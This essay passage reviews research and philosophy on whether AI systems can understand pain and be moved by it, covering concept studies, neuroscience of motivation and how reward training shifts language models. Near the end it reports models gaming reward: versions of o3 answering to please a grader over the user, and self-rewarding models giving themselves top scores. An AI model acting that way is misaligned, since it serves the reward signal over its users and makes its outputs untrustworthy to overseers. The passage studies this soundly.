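
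Because of this contrast, Chlapanis and colleagues think the models mostly have the relevant knowledge but don't use it as people do. A model that had never learned which words involve emotion should have failed both tasks. Similarly, someone asked what grief brings to mind might list "sorrow, mourning, loss, bereavement" without thinking of its physical effects, even though they would agree, if asked, that grief can tighten the throat and ruin the appetite.

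Evidence from inside two smaller models, Gemma 3 4B and 12B, supports this interpretation. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into simpler parts called features. They found features that tracked human ratings on most of the dimensions, often with correlations of 0.6 to 0.8. When they turned up a feature for internal states in the smaller model, the share of properties about internal states rose by 9.4%. The features weren't clean, since some also responded to words outside their category, but the models did seem to contain information that they rarely used in their lists. (Other researchers have found representations of emotions that affect how a model behaves, which is a separate matter from what it lists.)

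*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes a comparable gap for pain itself. Researchers added patterns of activity for pain, sadness and other states to language models and asked the models to report on their condition. A simple classifier that read the activity just before the report could tell pain from sadness at least 98% of the time. Yet the models did not report the pain, though in some trials a Llama model reported a change without calling it pain. This shows that a model can contain a distinct state that does not appear in its answer. The classifier's success is not evidence of what the models had learned, because the researchers had added the patterns themselves.

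The results on abstract words have other possible explanations. All 21 models had been further trained as assistants, which may have taught them to give thesaurus-like answers to such prompts. In the main experiment, people responded to German words while the models got English translations, though the second experiment avoided this problem. The automatic sorting was also imperfect, agreeing with a human annotator on 67% of answers, compared with 77% agreement between two human coders in the original study. But when the researchers sorted the answers of three leading models by hand, the average correlation barely changed.

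The gap between listing and rating could still matter in practice. A doctor who cares about patients might forget to ask whether one of them is in pain, but unlike the indifferent doctor, would need only a reminder. Chlapanis and colleagues measured something closer to forgetfulness than to indifference, although their task involved no patients or decisions.

### Sensations inside the body

Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation and Implications for Human-AI Alignment*, argue that text is an especially poor source of knowledge about interoception. Two people who disagree about the colour of a flower can look at it together, but neither can inspect a flutter in the other's stomach, so people may use the same words for different sensations without finding out. Many people are also bad at noticing or describing their internal states. Abe and colleagues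 conclude that even an enormous amount of text would leave out much of what people know about the insides of their bodies.

In an earlier study, 511 people rated how beautiful photographs were and marked on a picture of a body where they felt something. Higher beauty ratings went with stronger sensations in the upper abdomen and nowhere else in the body. Abe and colleagues put similar questions to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The models largely agreed with people about which emotions go with beauty, such as joy and satisfaction, but not about bodily sensations. Most of their answers linked beauty with weaker sensations in the hands and feet.

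The comparison wasn't quite fair, as Abe and colleagues acknowledge. People clicked on a picture, while the models had to give a number for each of seven body parts. Developers may also have trained models not to report bodily feelings. Abe and colleagues quote a principle that Anthropic published for training Claude, which favours the response least likely to imply that the model has a body. So a model could have learned what people feel in their stomachs and still have avoided reporting it.

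Their argument about language also proves less than it might seem to. People mean different things even by words for objects everyone can see. Xie and Alanwar cite a study that found between 5 and 13 measurably different meanings for common nouns such as "penguin" among 100 people. And if words can't convey inner sensations, people can't learn much about one another's sensations from conversation either, yet they still understand that a friend is hungry.

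Hunger and pain are also among the sensations that people write about most. They write accounts of famines and hunger strikes, guides to fasting, and questionnaires that list words for pain such as "burning", "stabbing" and "dull", but they rarely mention a slight feeling in the abdomen while looking at a nice photograph. So Abe and colleagues' argument is most convincing for details like this, which seldom get written down. GPT-4's good result on interoception fits this, since the task only required knowing roughly how much people feel something inside their bodies. Developers could fill some of the remaining gaps with other data, and Abe and colleagues suggest training AI systems on physiological measurements.

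### What Mary didn't know

Another worry, which no amount of extra data would settle, is that a system without feelings is missing something that isn't information. The philosopher Frank Jackson posed the best-known version in 1982. In his thought experiment, Mary is a brilliant scientist who has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room. She has learned every physical fact about colour and colour vision from books and a black-and-white television. When she leaves the room and sees something red for the first time, she seems to learn what it is like to see red.

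Jackson concluded that the physical facts leave something out, though he later changed his mind. Many philosophers think instead that Mary gains a new way of thinking about a fact she already knew. They say she acquires a phenomenal concept, which a person ordinarily gets by having the experience it refers to. Someone with a toothache can think of pain as "this feeling", which requires having felt pain. Others, including David Lewis, say Mary gains only abilities, such as recognising and imagining red.

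On all these views, Mary could have passed any written exam about colour before she left the room. This suggests a way to tell missing information from a missing felt quality. A model that doesn't know hungry people tend to be irritable will make mistakes about them, which a sentence or two of text could correct. If the model lacks only the felt quality of hunger, no text could supply it, but the lack need not cause any mistakes. The rating and listing studies can detect only missing information.

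In practice, feelings are also a source of information. Someone who has burned a hand can use the memory to answer a question that no book covers. The patients born insensitive to pain had no such memories, which may be why they rated some videos of injuries differently from other people. A model may have the same handicap, but it can compensate with other clues, such as a description of the injury.

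Harnad similarly divides understanding into the ability to do what someone who understands can do and the feeling of understanding a sentence. ChatGPT has a surprising amount of the ability, but he thinks it lacks both the feeling and a direct connection to the world. He admits that nobody can explain why a robot with such a connection would need the feeling too.

Having a phenomenal concept of pain isn't the same as being moved by pain. A scientist who had never felt pain could still spend a career trying to relieve it in others. If Grahek described the condition correctly, people with pain asymbolia feel pain but aren't moved to avoid it.

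### Can anything have meaning for a system that doesn't care?

The argument so far rests on the assumption that a system could know what pain is even if nothing mattered to it. Some philosophers deny this. In 1979 John Haugeland wrote that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn". In his view, people understand a story partly because they care what happens to themselves and to others, and a system that cares about nothing can only imitate understanding.

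Hubert Dreyfus, an early critic of AI, thought that people's bodies and needs determine which facts are relevant in a situation. A person walking into a kitchen notices the bread if they are hungry and the fire extinguisher if something is burning. Dreyfus thought that a computer without a body or needs would face an endless list of facts with no way to choose among them.

Enactivists, who see the mind as something living beings do as they keep themselves alive, go further. One of their standard examples is a bacterium that swims toward sugar. The sugar is food only because the bacterium needs it to stay alive. They think meaning begins with needs like this, so a language model, which doesn't have to do anything to keep existing, has no meanings of its own.

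If these philosophers are right, knowing what pain is and being moved by something are at least partly connected. Haugeland's complaint applies only to systems that care about nothing, so the indifferent doctor, who still cares about other things such as lunch and money, is not a counterexample.

One reply is that the objection relies on a demanding sense of "meaning". Conceptual role semantics doesn't require that anything matter to whoever uses a word, and neither does the chain of speakers from Pavlick's grandmother to her readers. Coelho Mollo and Millière's account does require a standard by which an internal state can be right or wrong, but training can supply one. An enactivist would answer that the standard then belongs to the people who did the training, and that the model has no stake in meeting it. That fairly describes many language models, but it is less clear why knowledge should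 require a stake, since a student who doesn't care about an exam can still know the answers.

Dreyfus's version makes a testable prediction, and it hasn't held up well. Language models usually pick out what is relevant in an ordinary situation, including that a hungry person will want the bread, without getting lost in an endless list of facts. They don't pick out the same things as people in every task, as their lists for abstract words show.

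Even if the objection is right, it only requires that something matter to the system. A robot that had to keep its battery charged would have a need of its own, so an enactivist might accept that the word "charger" meant something to it. But the robot could be as indifferent to the patient's pain as the doctor is.

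## How does a brain attach motivation to a concept, and does that take a body?

The salt lever experiment showed that when a rat suddenly needs salt, the memory of a salty taste can become attractive to it. This could have evolved fairly easily, because the nerves from the tongue follow much the same route in every rat. The thought "my friend is in pain" makes most people want to help, but no nerve carries that thought. A person must first learn who the friend is and perhaps what a migraine is, and the exact brain cells that represent these things differ from person to person. The brain must therefore have some way of attaching motivation to concepts that did not exist when its basic wiring formed.

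### Why genes can't point to a concept

Turner set out the difficulty in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), a post that grew partly out of discussions with Pope. He starts with an AI whose programmers want it to value trees. As the AI learns about the world, it will probably form a concept of a tree. But before training, the programmers don't know where or in what form the network will store that concept, so they can't write code that counts the trees the AI believes exist.

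Turner argues that genes face the same obstacle. They can't specify a circuit that activates exactly when a person thinks about death and then makes the person afraid, or one that detects thoughts about family, cheating on a partner or someone's higher status. Byrnes, who broadly agrees, adds in the comments on *The heritability of human values* that young children may have no concept of death. When a child acquires one, nothing has fixed in advance which neurons will store it.

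The senses are an exception. Genes lay out the path from the eye to the brain, so they could connect a simple detector for cute faces to cells in the retina and have it trigger a reward. If Turner is right, inborn rewards have to attach to simple signals like this, and learning has to account for other motivations. Shard theory therefore assumes that a baby is born with a response to sugar on the tongue and learns to love juice.

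Turner doubts that each concept forms in roughly the same place in everyone, where an inborn circuit could check for it, because people blind from birth develop very different functional areas in their brains. A circuit that checked the usual location for the concept of a person would miss it in a blind person, so it could not explain why blind people care about others. He doesn't treat this as proof, and at first put the chance that evolution had found some other workaround at under 4%. He raised it to 8% after a conversation and lowered it to 3% in August 2022.

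### Miller's objection from heritability

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller thinks this argument misunderstands evolution. In *The heritability of human values* (2022), he points out that genes build slightly different bodies and brains in each generation and natural selection keeps the versions that work, so genes never have to locate anything in a finished brain. Genes also build retinas and spines without access to the finished organ. Miller argues that if this lack of access ruled out inborn values, it would rule out retinas and spines as well.

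Pope replied in the comments on Miller's essay that he and Turner were describing a constraint on how a fixed circuit can connect to a learned world model. Evolution has to work within that constraint, as a cell does within the laws of chemistry. The comparison with retinas doesn't remove the constraint, because a retina takes much the same form in everyone, while a concept of death depends on what a child happens to see and hear.

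Miller's other argument is empirical and rests on heritability, the share of the variation among people in a population that is associated with genetic differences between them. Miller cites a 2015 analysis of twin studies that covered 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins. The average heritability was 0.49, and growing up in the same family typically made a negligible difference. That average covers traits ranging from social values to heart function, not values alone. But Miller also reports moderate heritability for many values, and about 0.40 for the main personality traits, which include how much people value friendliness and compassion.

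Heritability also often rises with age. For intelligence, it rises from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood, and one study found that the heritability of helpful behaviour rose between the ages of two and seven. Miller thinks shard theory implies the opposite, because if genes supply only a few simple rewards at birth and people learn the rest from experience, heritability should fall as experience accumulates.

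The replies to Miller accept most of these findings but dispute the conclusions he draws from them. Pope said he would have guessed that genes explain about half the variation in a typical trait, including values. He said his theory is about how they do it. Byrnes wasn't surprised that heritability rises with age. He imagines a girl whose inborn rewards would make authoritarian ideas appealing but who has never heard any. She won't be an authoritarian child, but as an adult she will probably come across the arguments and like them. Genes can also change what a person finds rewarding later in life, as they do at puberty.

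We can't infer how genes influence a trait from its high heritability. Babies who find a smiling face slightly more rewarding than others do may grow up more sociable, for example. A twin study would count that difference as genetic, even though no gene had to locate the concept of a friend. Miller's data show that genes influence values, which Turner's argument allows, but not that genes attach rewards directly to concepts.

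Still, Miller reasonably warned that calling a value "learned" tends to stop people from asking what it evolved to do. Genes can rely on things that almost every child will encounter, such as gravity and other people, so a value can depend on learning and still develop reliably. Pope and Turner called the inborn reward circuitry "crude", but Byrnes wouldn't. He guesses that describing it would take thousands of lines of code, compared with millions or billions for everything an adult wants.

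### From a spider to someone else's pain

Byrnes (2022) proposes a detailed answer to the puzzle in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, a post he last revised in January 2026. In his example, an acquaintance called Rita makes a remark about politics that implies he is stupid. He understands the remark, and it stings. He wants to explain how the pattern of brain activity that represents the remark reaches the inborn circuits that make it sting.

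Byrnes calls this a "symbol grounding problem", but unlike Harnad's, it concerns motivational anchoring. The listener already knows what Rita meant, and the puzzle is why it matters to him.

He answers by dividing the brain into two subsystems. The cortex, the amygdala and some other regions make up a "Learning Subsystem", which starts with no knowledge of the world. The hypothalamus and brainstem make up a "Steering Subsystem" of genetically specified circuits. For example, one group of neurons in the hypothalamus apparently responds to undernourishment. It produces the sensation of hunger, makes getting food rewarding, slows growth and dulls pain.

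Scientists disagree about this division. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026), Byrnes reports that many computational neuroscientists would probably accept that the cortex learns from scratch, while most evolutionary psychologists would reject this in favour of specialised inborn modules. In Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience*, another researcher describes coming to a related idea in 2016, that evolution gave the brain many specific signals for training different parts of the cortex.

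Byrnes (2024), in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, uses fear of spiders to show how the two systems could connect. When a spider scuttles across a table, a circuit in the brainstem responds to its rough shape and jerky motion and makes the person tense. The circuit can mistakenly respond to a centipede, and it may miss a venomous spider that sits still. Meanwhile, the cortex represents the spider in its own learned way.

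Other groups of neurons, which Byrnes calls short-term predictors, take input from the cortex and learn to predict the brainstem's reaction. When a predictor fails to predict a reaction that occurs, a correction signal makes it respond more strongly to whatever the cortex was representing at the time. Soon the predictor responds to the word "spider", and its output can trigger the reaction by itself. The person now tenses when told there is a spider behind them, even though the brainstem has detected nothing.

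This gets around Turner's obstacle because genes only have to specify where the predictor sends its output and which inborn reaction corrects it. Learning then connects the predictor to the concept, so genes don't have to specify which neurons in the cortex will represent a spider. A commenter on Turner's post calls this kind of solution "proxy matching", because a simple inborn detector stands in for the concept until learning takes over.

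The commenter's example is imprinting, in which a newly hatched bird learns to follow its mother. Baby geese imprint 13 to 16 hours after hatching. Byrnes suggests that during those hours a simple detector picks out something roughly mother-like and trains a predictor to recognise it, and that the predictor then stops learning. A gosling that sees a boot at the right moment will follow the boot. We would expect this kind of mistake if genes supplied a rough visual template instead of the concept of a mother.

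Timing also matters in Byrnes's account, because someone who was daydreaming about Taylor Swift when the spider appeared could otherwise end up afraid of her. He suggests that the brainstem first pulls the person's attention to the spider, and that the predictor learns only while attention is on what the person is seeing.

A friend's pain is harder to explain, because no sense organ detects it. Byrnes starts with a predictor that has learned to make a person cringe in response to certain patterns in the cortex, such as the one for "my stomach is getting punched". When the person sees someone else get punched, the cortex represents "his stomach is getting punched", a pattern that partly overlaps with the first, so the predictor sends a weaker cringe signal to the hypothalamus and brainstem. Byrnes calls this a transient empathetic simulation. It is fast and involuntary, like thinking of a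 chair when you see one.

Nobody has punched the onlooker, so the signal could cause two problems. The inborn circuits might respond as if the onlooker had been hurt, or the learning process might treat the signal as an error and gradually remove it. Byrnes proposes that the brain avoids the first problem with an inborn detector for other people, which responds to cues such as faces and voices. The detector briefly draws attention away from the onlooker's own internal sensations, so the inborn circuits can treat any feeling signalled at that moment as the other person's. Byrnes suggests that the brain avoids the second problem because these circuits withhold the usual correction whenever they detect a simulation.

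### The same signal can produce spite

At this point, the brain has registered the other person's feeling in a form that inborn circuits can use. Whether the onlooker reacts kindly depends on how those circuits respond. Byrnes proposes a "compassion / spite circuit" that also takes account of how much the onlooker likes the other person. It makes the onlooker feel bad when a friend is hurt and good when an enemy is hurt (schadenfreude).

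Byrnes also gives the example of envy, where someone else's happiness makes a person unhappy, and points out that an angry person can get angrier when they see that the other person is calm. He has since come to doubt that envy is a social instinct. A child who sees another child's juice box may simply want juice and be frustrated at not having any, much as they would be if they found an empty shelf.

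Ordinary empathy lasts longer in Byrnes's account. If the simulation is strong and persistent enough, the onlooker's feelings come to match the other person's. The onlooker then has a reason to help, since relieving the other person will relieve the onlooker too. But the onlooker could get the same relief by looking away, as people with compassion fatigue sometimes do.

So two people can understand equally well that someone is in pain and be moved in opposite directions. The indifferent doctor gave the patient's pain no weight, while a spiteful doctor would treat it as a reason to withhold the drug. This is a problem for the hope that a vivid enough understanding of suffering will produce kindness by itself. In Byrnes's account, even someone who briefly simulates another person's feeling could be moved either to help or to harm them.

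It is uncertain how much of this is true of real brains. Byrnes is very confident in the general division of the brain and in the predictors, but calls his examples of particular social instincts speculative and "oversimplified at best". He doesn't know where the detector for other people is, and can only guess that it is in a certain part of the hypothalamus. His best evidence is that researchers have found small groups of hypothalamic neurons that control aggression and parenting in rodents. His case for the simulations is based largely on introspection and on not being able to think of another mechanism. Nobody has yet traced the whole path in a brain from the concept of another person's pain to the urge to help.

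### How hunger changes what food is worth

Scientists have worked out the link between bodily need and reward more precisely for hunger, thirst and temperature. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, describe the body's state as a set of quantities, each with an ideal level or set point. An animal's drive is a measure of how far its body is from those set points. The reward for any outcome is the amount by which the outcome reduces the drive:

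reward = drive before − drive after

Suppose the only quantity is energy, its set point is 10, and the drive is the square of energy's distance from 10. A piece of food adds 2 units.

| Energy before eating | Drive before | Energy after eating | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 36 | 6 | 16 | +20 |
| 9 | 1 | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 12 | 4 | −4 |

For this food, the reward is 4 × (9 − energy before eating), so each extra unit of energy the animal already has lowers the reward by 4. The animal can recognise the food, remember where to find it and know that it adds 2 units, and this knowledge is equally accurate in every row. The reward differs between rows only because the body's energy level does.

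When there are several quantities, Keramati and Gutkin raise each distance to a power *n*, add the results and take the *m*th root. Setting *n* to 4 and *m* to 2 doesn't change the numbers in the table. But if the animal at energy level 4 is also 6 units short of water, the same food is worth about 11.5 instead of 20. This matches the known effect that an unrelated need makes a reward less valuable to an animal.

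Keramati and Gutkin also proved that an animal that maximizes this reward will keep its body as close as possible to its set points, provided it values earlier rewards more than later ones. The condition is necessary because later gains could otherwise cancel earlier losses. An animal that falls from energy level 8 to level 2 loses 60 units of reward and gains 60 by eating its way back to 8. If timing made no difference, nearly starving and then recovering would be as good as staying at 8.

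An animal can also learn to act before a need arises. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin describe, animals received a daily injection of alcohol after a distinctive cue. Alcohol lowers body temperature, but over eight days the drop gradually disappeared. On the ninth day, the cue came without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm themselves in response to the cue. Under the theory, this would be rewarding because warming up in advance keeps the body closer to its set point overall.

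The formula gives the reward for eating, but an animal can still expect the wrong reward beforehand. In the example's numbers, Balleine's full rats kept pressing the lever because they had received +20 for the pellets and had never learned that a pellet could be worth −4.

Animals also have to estimate how much good a food will do, because they taste it long before they digest it. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that taste and other sensations in the mouth supply the estimate, and that very tasty food can lead to overeating because the estimate is wrong. So even for hunger, the brain responds partly to a learned or inborn sign of what the body needs.

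### What the body contributes

In this theory, the body supplies a quantity that rises and falls, such as energy, and evolution supplies a rule that turns changes in that quantity into reward. A programmer could write both. Keramati and Gutkin tested their explanation of the alcohol experiment on 500 simulated agents, whose body temperature was a number in a computer program. The agents learned to warm themselves before the alcohol arrived. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (2021) developed the approach further for artificial agents.

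Byrnes takes a similar view of embodiment in general. He points out that the Irish writer Christopher Nolan was quadriplegic all his life and still became an acclaimed author and poet. If some bodily signal, such as a hormone, turned out to be essential, programmers could simulate it. Nolan's case concerns intelligence more than motivation, and he did have a body that got hungry and felt pain. But the point about simulation applies to motivation too, because an inborn circuit responds to a signal regardless of its source.

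Byrnes thinks a system like this can't do without the reward rule. If MuZero, a program that learns to play games, always received a reward of zero, it would go on acting at random forever and would never start fighting for justice. He thinks that all human desires, including the desire for justice, come directly or indirectly from inborn rewards. A future AI that learned as the brain does would also need a reward rule, which its programmers could write however they liked. They could leave out hunger and include something like compassion, if they knew how to specify it.

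A commenter on Turner's post offers a plausible historical explanation for why so many human motives are bodily. Long before animals had a cortex, organisms had systems for finding food, avoiding danger and keeping their internal state within safe limits. When brains that learn detailed world models appeared, evolution could connect them to those older systems instead of starting again. Unlike learned concepts, interoceptive signals such as hunger gave genes a fixed place to attach goals. This would explain why human motivation grew out of the body, but it doesn't show that every kind of motivation has to.

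Some researchers think a simulated need leaves out something essential. Balduzzi (2026), in *Affective Valence as the Interoceptive Rate of Change of Jacobian Scale*, argues that only a self-sustaining system can feel good or bad, one that runs down towards something like death unless it acts to prevent this. In his theory, a good feeling is the system registering, through its internal signals, that it is moving away from that end. He objects to theories in which a modeller chooses the set point, as in the example above, where 10 is the right amount of energy only because the modeller chose it. Proposals to build machines with vulnerable bodies are based on similar ideas.

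Balduzzi's theory is about feelings, so it could be right even if a simulated need is enough for motivation. An agent whose energy is just a number may feel no hunger. But if its reward depends on that number, it will still learn to look for food when the number is low and ignore food when the number is high. Food would then affect its choices, which is all that motivational anchoring requires.

### Values learned from other people's words

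Hunger and pain are easy to connect to the body, but people also value honesty, religious observance and the survival of the blue whale. Beren Millidge, who works on neuroscience and machine learning, argues that most human values are concepts people learn from language and culture, and that these are only loosely connected to inborn drives. He calls this account speculative and expects many of its details to be wrong.

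In Millidge's account, a child who learns to predict what people say also learns which ideas go together. "Honest" often appears near "good" and "brave", and "liar" near "bad". At first, this web of associations is only knowledge about how people talk. The brain's reward system then gives some of the concepts in the web a positive or negative valence. A child whose parents smile when they say "good" comes to like being good, and some of this liking spreads to closely associated concepts, such as honesty.

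Motivation can spread between concepts that aren't logically connected. Someone who strongly supports one political cause and keeps hearing about it alongside another may come to support the second too. Millidge thinks this is why unrelated political opinions often cluster together and why propaganda can work through repetition alone.

He also thinks inborn rewards have less influence once people are comfortable. A starving person will spend most of their effort on finding food, but someone with a full fridge and a free afternoon gets little guidance from hunger or pain and may instead ask what they ought to do. They get most of the answer from their culture, and can then plan by imagining what a good person would do, without any immediate reward for doing it.

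Byrnes and Millidge agree that reward attaches motivation to learned concepts, but disagree mainly about how much inborn drives shape the result. Byrnes would probably attribute much of culture's influence to an inborn desire to be liked and admired. For example, a teenager might adopt an older friend's values because the friend's approval is rewarding. Millidge would give more weight to the associations the teenager had already absorbed.

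Miller's twin data are weaker evidence against Millidge than they may seem. Growing up in the same family typically had little effect on the traits in those studies, but a twin study can only explain differences among the people in it. If nearly everyone in a country learns that honesty is good, that lesson won't show up as a difference between families, however much it affects what people do. The data are therefore better evidence against the idea that parents determine their children's values than against the idea that a whole culture does.

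If Millidge is right, rather little of the content of human values comes from bodily experience. A system trained only on text could learn much of the same web of concepts, including that people call cruelty bad. That would give it what Itkes and Kron call semantic valence. For "bad" to count against an action, the system would still need something that does what reward does in the child, though it would not have to be a parent's smile or a scraped knee.

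## What plays the part of reward circuits when a language model is trained?

Inborn reward circuits make a child care about some of the things they learn about. Language models have no such circuits, but developers train them in several stages, and each stage changes what a model is likely to do. Depending on the stage, the training program scores how well the model predicts text, how closely it matches chosen examples, how much people like its answers, or whether it completes a task.

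### From predicting text to earning reward

Pretraining comes first and gives the model most of its knowledge, along with the ability to continue almost any document. After "My knee has been killing me all week", the model might write a doctor's reply, another patient's complaint or a joke at the writer's expense, since people have written all three after sentences like that. Later training stages start from the probabilities pretraining gives these continuations.

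Developers then fine-tune the model. It is still trained to predict text, but the developers now choose the text, usually a large set of requests with good answers. If the answers to people with sore knees ask how the injury happened and suggest ice, the model becomes more likely to write that kind of answer and less likely to write the joke. The examples don't show how much worse the joke would have been, because they contain only good answers.

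Preference-based reward also uses bad answers. People compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second network, called a reward model, to predict which one people will choose. The reward model scores each answer, and on the usual scale, people should prefer an answer that scores one point higher than another about 73% of the time. The language model then writes new answers, and the training program makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Human reactions to suffering can affect training through these comparisons. If raters wince at a callous reply and choose the other answer, the reward model, which has no such reaction, will learn to give callous replies low scores.

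Developers also reward models for completing tasks. Kyars's *What is RLVR?* describes reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards as training on outcomes that a program can check, such as whether code runs correctly. In one common method, the model attempts the same problem several times, and training makes responses like the above-average attempts more likely. This training can consist entirely of maths problems, with no examples of people in distress.

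None of these signals is pain or hunger. A wrong prediction or a failed test doesn't damage a body or deprive it of anything. The reward is a number that the training program normally computes after the model has finished answering. Whether or not the model has experiences, that number isn't one of them. A pinprick hurts a baby now and also changes how the baby reacts later, but a low reward only changes how the model responds later. Pope also mentions in his interview with AXRP that people's reward circuitry supervises them throughout their lives, whereas developers usually add reward only after pretraining.

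A model's own reports don't show that reward feels like anything either. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) had a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, choose its own reward after each answer by naming a number from 0 to 9, which the training program then used. Most of the questions were about the model itself. Zhong ran this 60 times, with the same starting model and the same prompts in the same order.

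The starting model always denied having feelings. After training, many versions said they had feelings and a few said they were suffering, while others said they loved the universe or gave themselves the top score. Many also said yes to any question, which explains some of the claims. Zhong calls this a toy project, but it shows how easily training can change what a model says about its feelings, even when the reward is just a digit the model itself generated.

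### How reward changes the odds

If developers only maximized a reward model's score, the language model might drift into strange text that happens to score well. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

expected reward − β × divergence from the starting model

The divergence (in full, the Kullback–Leibler divergence) is zero if training has changed nothing, and it grows as the trained model favours answers that the starting model rarely gave. To calculate it, take the logarithm of how many times more likely each answer has become, and average over the answers the trained model gives. The number β (beta) sets how much each unit of divergence costs. The probabilities that maximize this objective have a simple form:

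new probability of an answer = starting probability × exp(reward / β) ÷ Z

Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a distressed person writes to a model that can only comfort or ignore them, and β is 0.5. A reward of 1 multiplies an answer's starting probability by exp(2), or about 7.39, before division by Z.

| | Comfort | Ignore |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.20 | 0.80 |
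| After a reward of 1 for comforting | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| After a reward of 1 for ignoring | 0.03 | 0.97 |

In the middle row, the weight on comforting rises from 0.20 to 1.48 while the weight on ignoring stays at 0.80, so the trained model comforts 1.48/2.28, or 65%, of the time. The penalty keeps it from always comforting. Always comforting would bring a reward of 1 and a divergence penalty of 0.80, for a net score of 0.20, the same as the starting model's. Comforting 65% of the time brings a reward of 0.65 and a penalty of 0.24, for a net score of 0.41, and no other mixture scores higher.

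The starting odds matter as much as the reward. If the starting model comforted people only once in a thousand replies, the same reward would raise that to about seven in a thousand. Raising it to 65% would take a reward of nearly 3.8. If the starting probability were exactly zero, no reward could raise it. With a smaller β, the reward has more effect, and at β = 0.1 the model in the table would end up comforting people almost every time.

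Neither change requires the model to learn or forget anything about distress. The model that comforts 65% of the time and the one that comforts 3% of the time could score equally well on an exam about grief. In practice, reward training can also add or damage knowledge, but the calculation doesn't depend on that.

A comforting reply doesn't by itself show that a person's distress moved the model, because the model might have learned to write "I'm so sorry" to everyone. But if training rewards comfort only when the person is distressed, the model can get the reward reliably only if something inside it distinguishes distressed people from others and affects its reply. Reward would then give a representation already formed in pretraining more influence over the model's replies, much as reinforcement does in shard theory.

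### How much depends on where the model starts

*TRACE* (2026) gives a quantitative example of the effect of starting odds, though for a skill rather than a value. The researchers trained agents to search for causes in data and counted how often an agent correctly identified the whole cause.

| Training | Share fully correct |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on examples only | 0.637 |
| Reward only, starting from the base model | 0.434 |
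| Fine-tuning, then the same reward | 0.757 |
| Fine-tuning, then the same reward with a divergence penalty | 0.724 |

The same reward led to very different results depending on the agent's earlier training. Reward could strengthen good searches only when the agent produced some, and fine-tuning made them more common. This probably explains why the starting point mattered even without a divergence penalty.

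Reward training also made the agents less accurate in cases with no signal to find. The fine-tuned agents were right 76% of the time before it, 49% after it, and 30% when it included the penalty. They may have learned to name a cause whether or not there was one.

A penalty like this involves a trade-off. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Koller (2026) studied how models drift into odd, sometimes nonsensical language in their written reasoning. He proved that this drift can continue without limit under task reward, but not under fine-tuning on examples. He also proved that developers can't limit the drift without also limiting the expected reward. In his experiments, the drift arose when models learned reasoning tasks that the starting model couldn't already do.

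Reward training may change little inside a model. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, found that a single direction of change in a model's parameters accounted for over 99% of its improvement in reasoning. This fits the idea that reward mostly redirects abilities the model already has. But they measured reasoning performance, and a change in what a model prioritizes might look different.

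### Does text prediction already supply values?

In the AXRP interview, Pope argues that people have values in two ways. They prefer some plans to others, and some plans are more likely to come to mind in the first place. Someone wondering how to get a friend's mother out of a burning building will think of firefighters carrying her to safety. They probably won't think of an explosion that throws her body into the street, although that would also get her out, so they don't have to reject that plan.

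Pope's other example is an experiment that penalizes groups of beetles for breeding too fast. Many people would wrongly guess that the beetles will evolve to nobly eat less or have fewer young. This mistake shows how people's sense of what is appropriate influences even their guesses about insects.

A model that has learned to predict human writing will also suggest the firefighters, so if Pope is right, pretraining gives a model some of its values as well as its knowledge. The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen likewise claims that text prediction conveys values. In the formula, the starting probabilities roughly correspond to the plans that come to mind, and the rewards to the preferences among them. But a person can compare two plans when deciding, while the reward acts during training. After training, the model in the example has a 65% chance of comforting someone, and it need not contain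 anything that compares comforting with ignoring.

Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, objected that people also think first of what they have done before or what is easy, and these habits don't seem to be values. Pope replied that values are mostly the tendencies that other people encourage and that a person endorses on reflection. A programmer may want to remain a good person but not care about staying better at Python than at JavaScript. This reply is sensible for people, but it weakens the argument about pretrained models, because they have many tendencies and it isn't clear that they endorse any of them.

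A pretrained model's tendencies also depend on whose words it is predicting. A patient's distress makes comfort more likely when the model continues a hospice nurse's diary, but a victim's distress may make a request for money more likely when it continues a scammer's chat log. One way to test Pope's claim is to keep the distress the same and change the speaker. If the effect of the distress on the model's choices changes with the speaker, the model is using its knowledge of how such people behave and has no settled concern of its own.

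Whether this counts as motivation depends on how broadly we define the word. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* uses it for any pattern inside an AI that favours actions the AI believes will lead to some result. Even a tendency to close brackets in code qualifies. By that standard, pretraining gives a model thousands of motivations. It can also provide motivational anchoring within a context, since distress counts as a reason to offer comfort while the model is writing as the nurse. But it gives the model no reason to write as the nurse rather than the scammer.

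Pope's view seems right about where a model's behaviour starts, but later stages of training strongly influence which of the available characters the model plays. Human text contains plenty of considerate people, so developers who want a considerate assistant don't have to build consideration out of arithmetic rewards. They do have to make those people's responses more likely than the others. Zhong's 60 runs show how much can depend on this, since they all began with the same pretraining but produced models that described themselves in very different ways.

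### Models that side with their grader

In the juice example, the baby comes to want juice, which suggests that reward need not make a system value reward. Pope similarly says that although prediction error shaped GPT-4, GPT-4 doesn't have the goal of reducing it unless someone prompts it very oddly. There is now evidence that long training on task reward can make some models care about what earns reward.

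Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 saved at different points in its reward training, before any safety training. In one case, a user asked a late version for a random odd number. The prompt also contained stray data indicating that a grader, the automated process that scores answers, would reward even numbers. The model answered 4.

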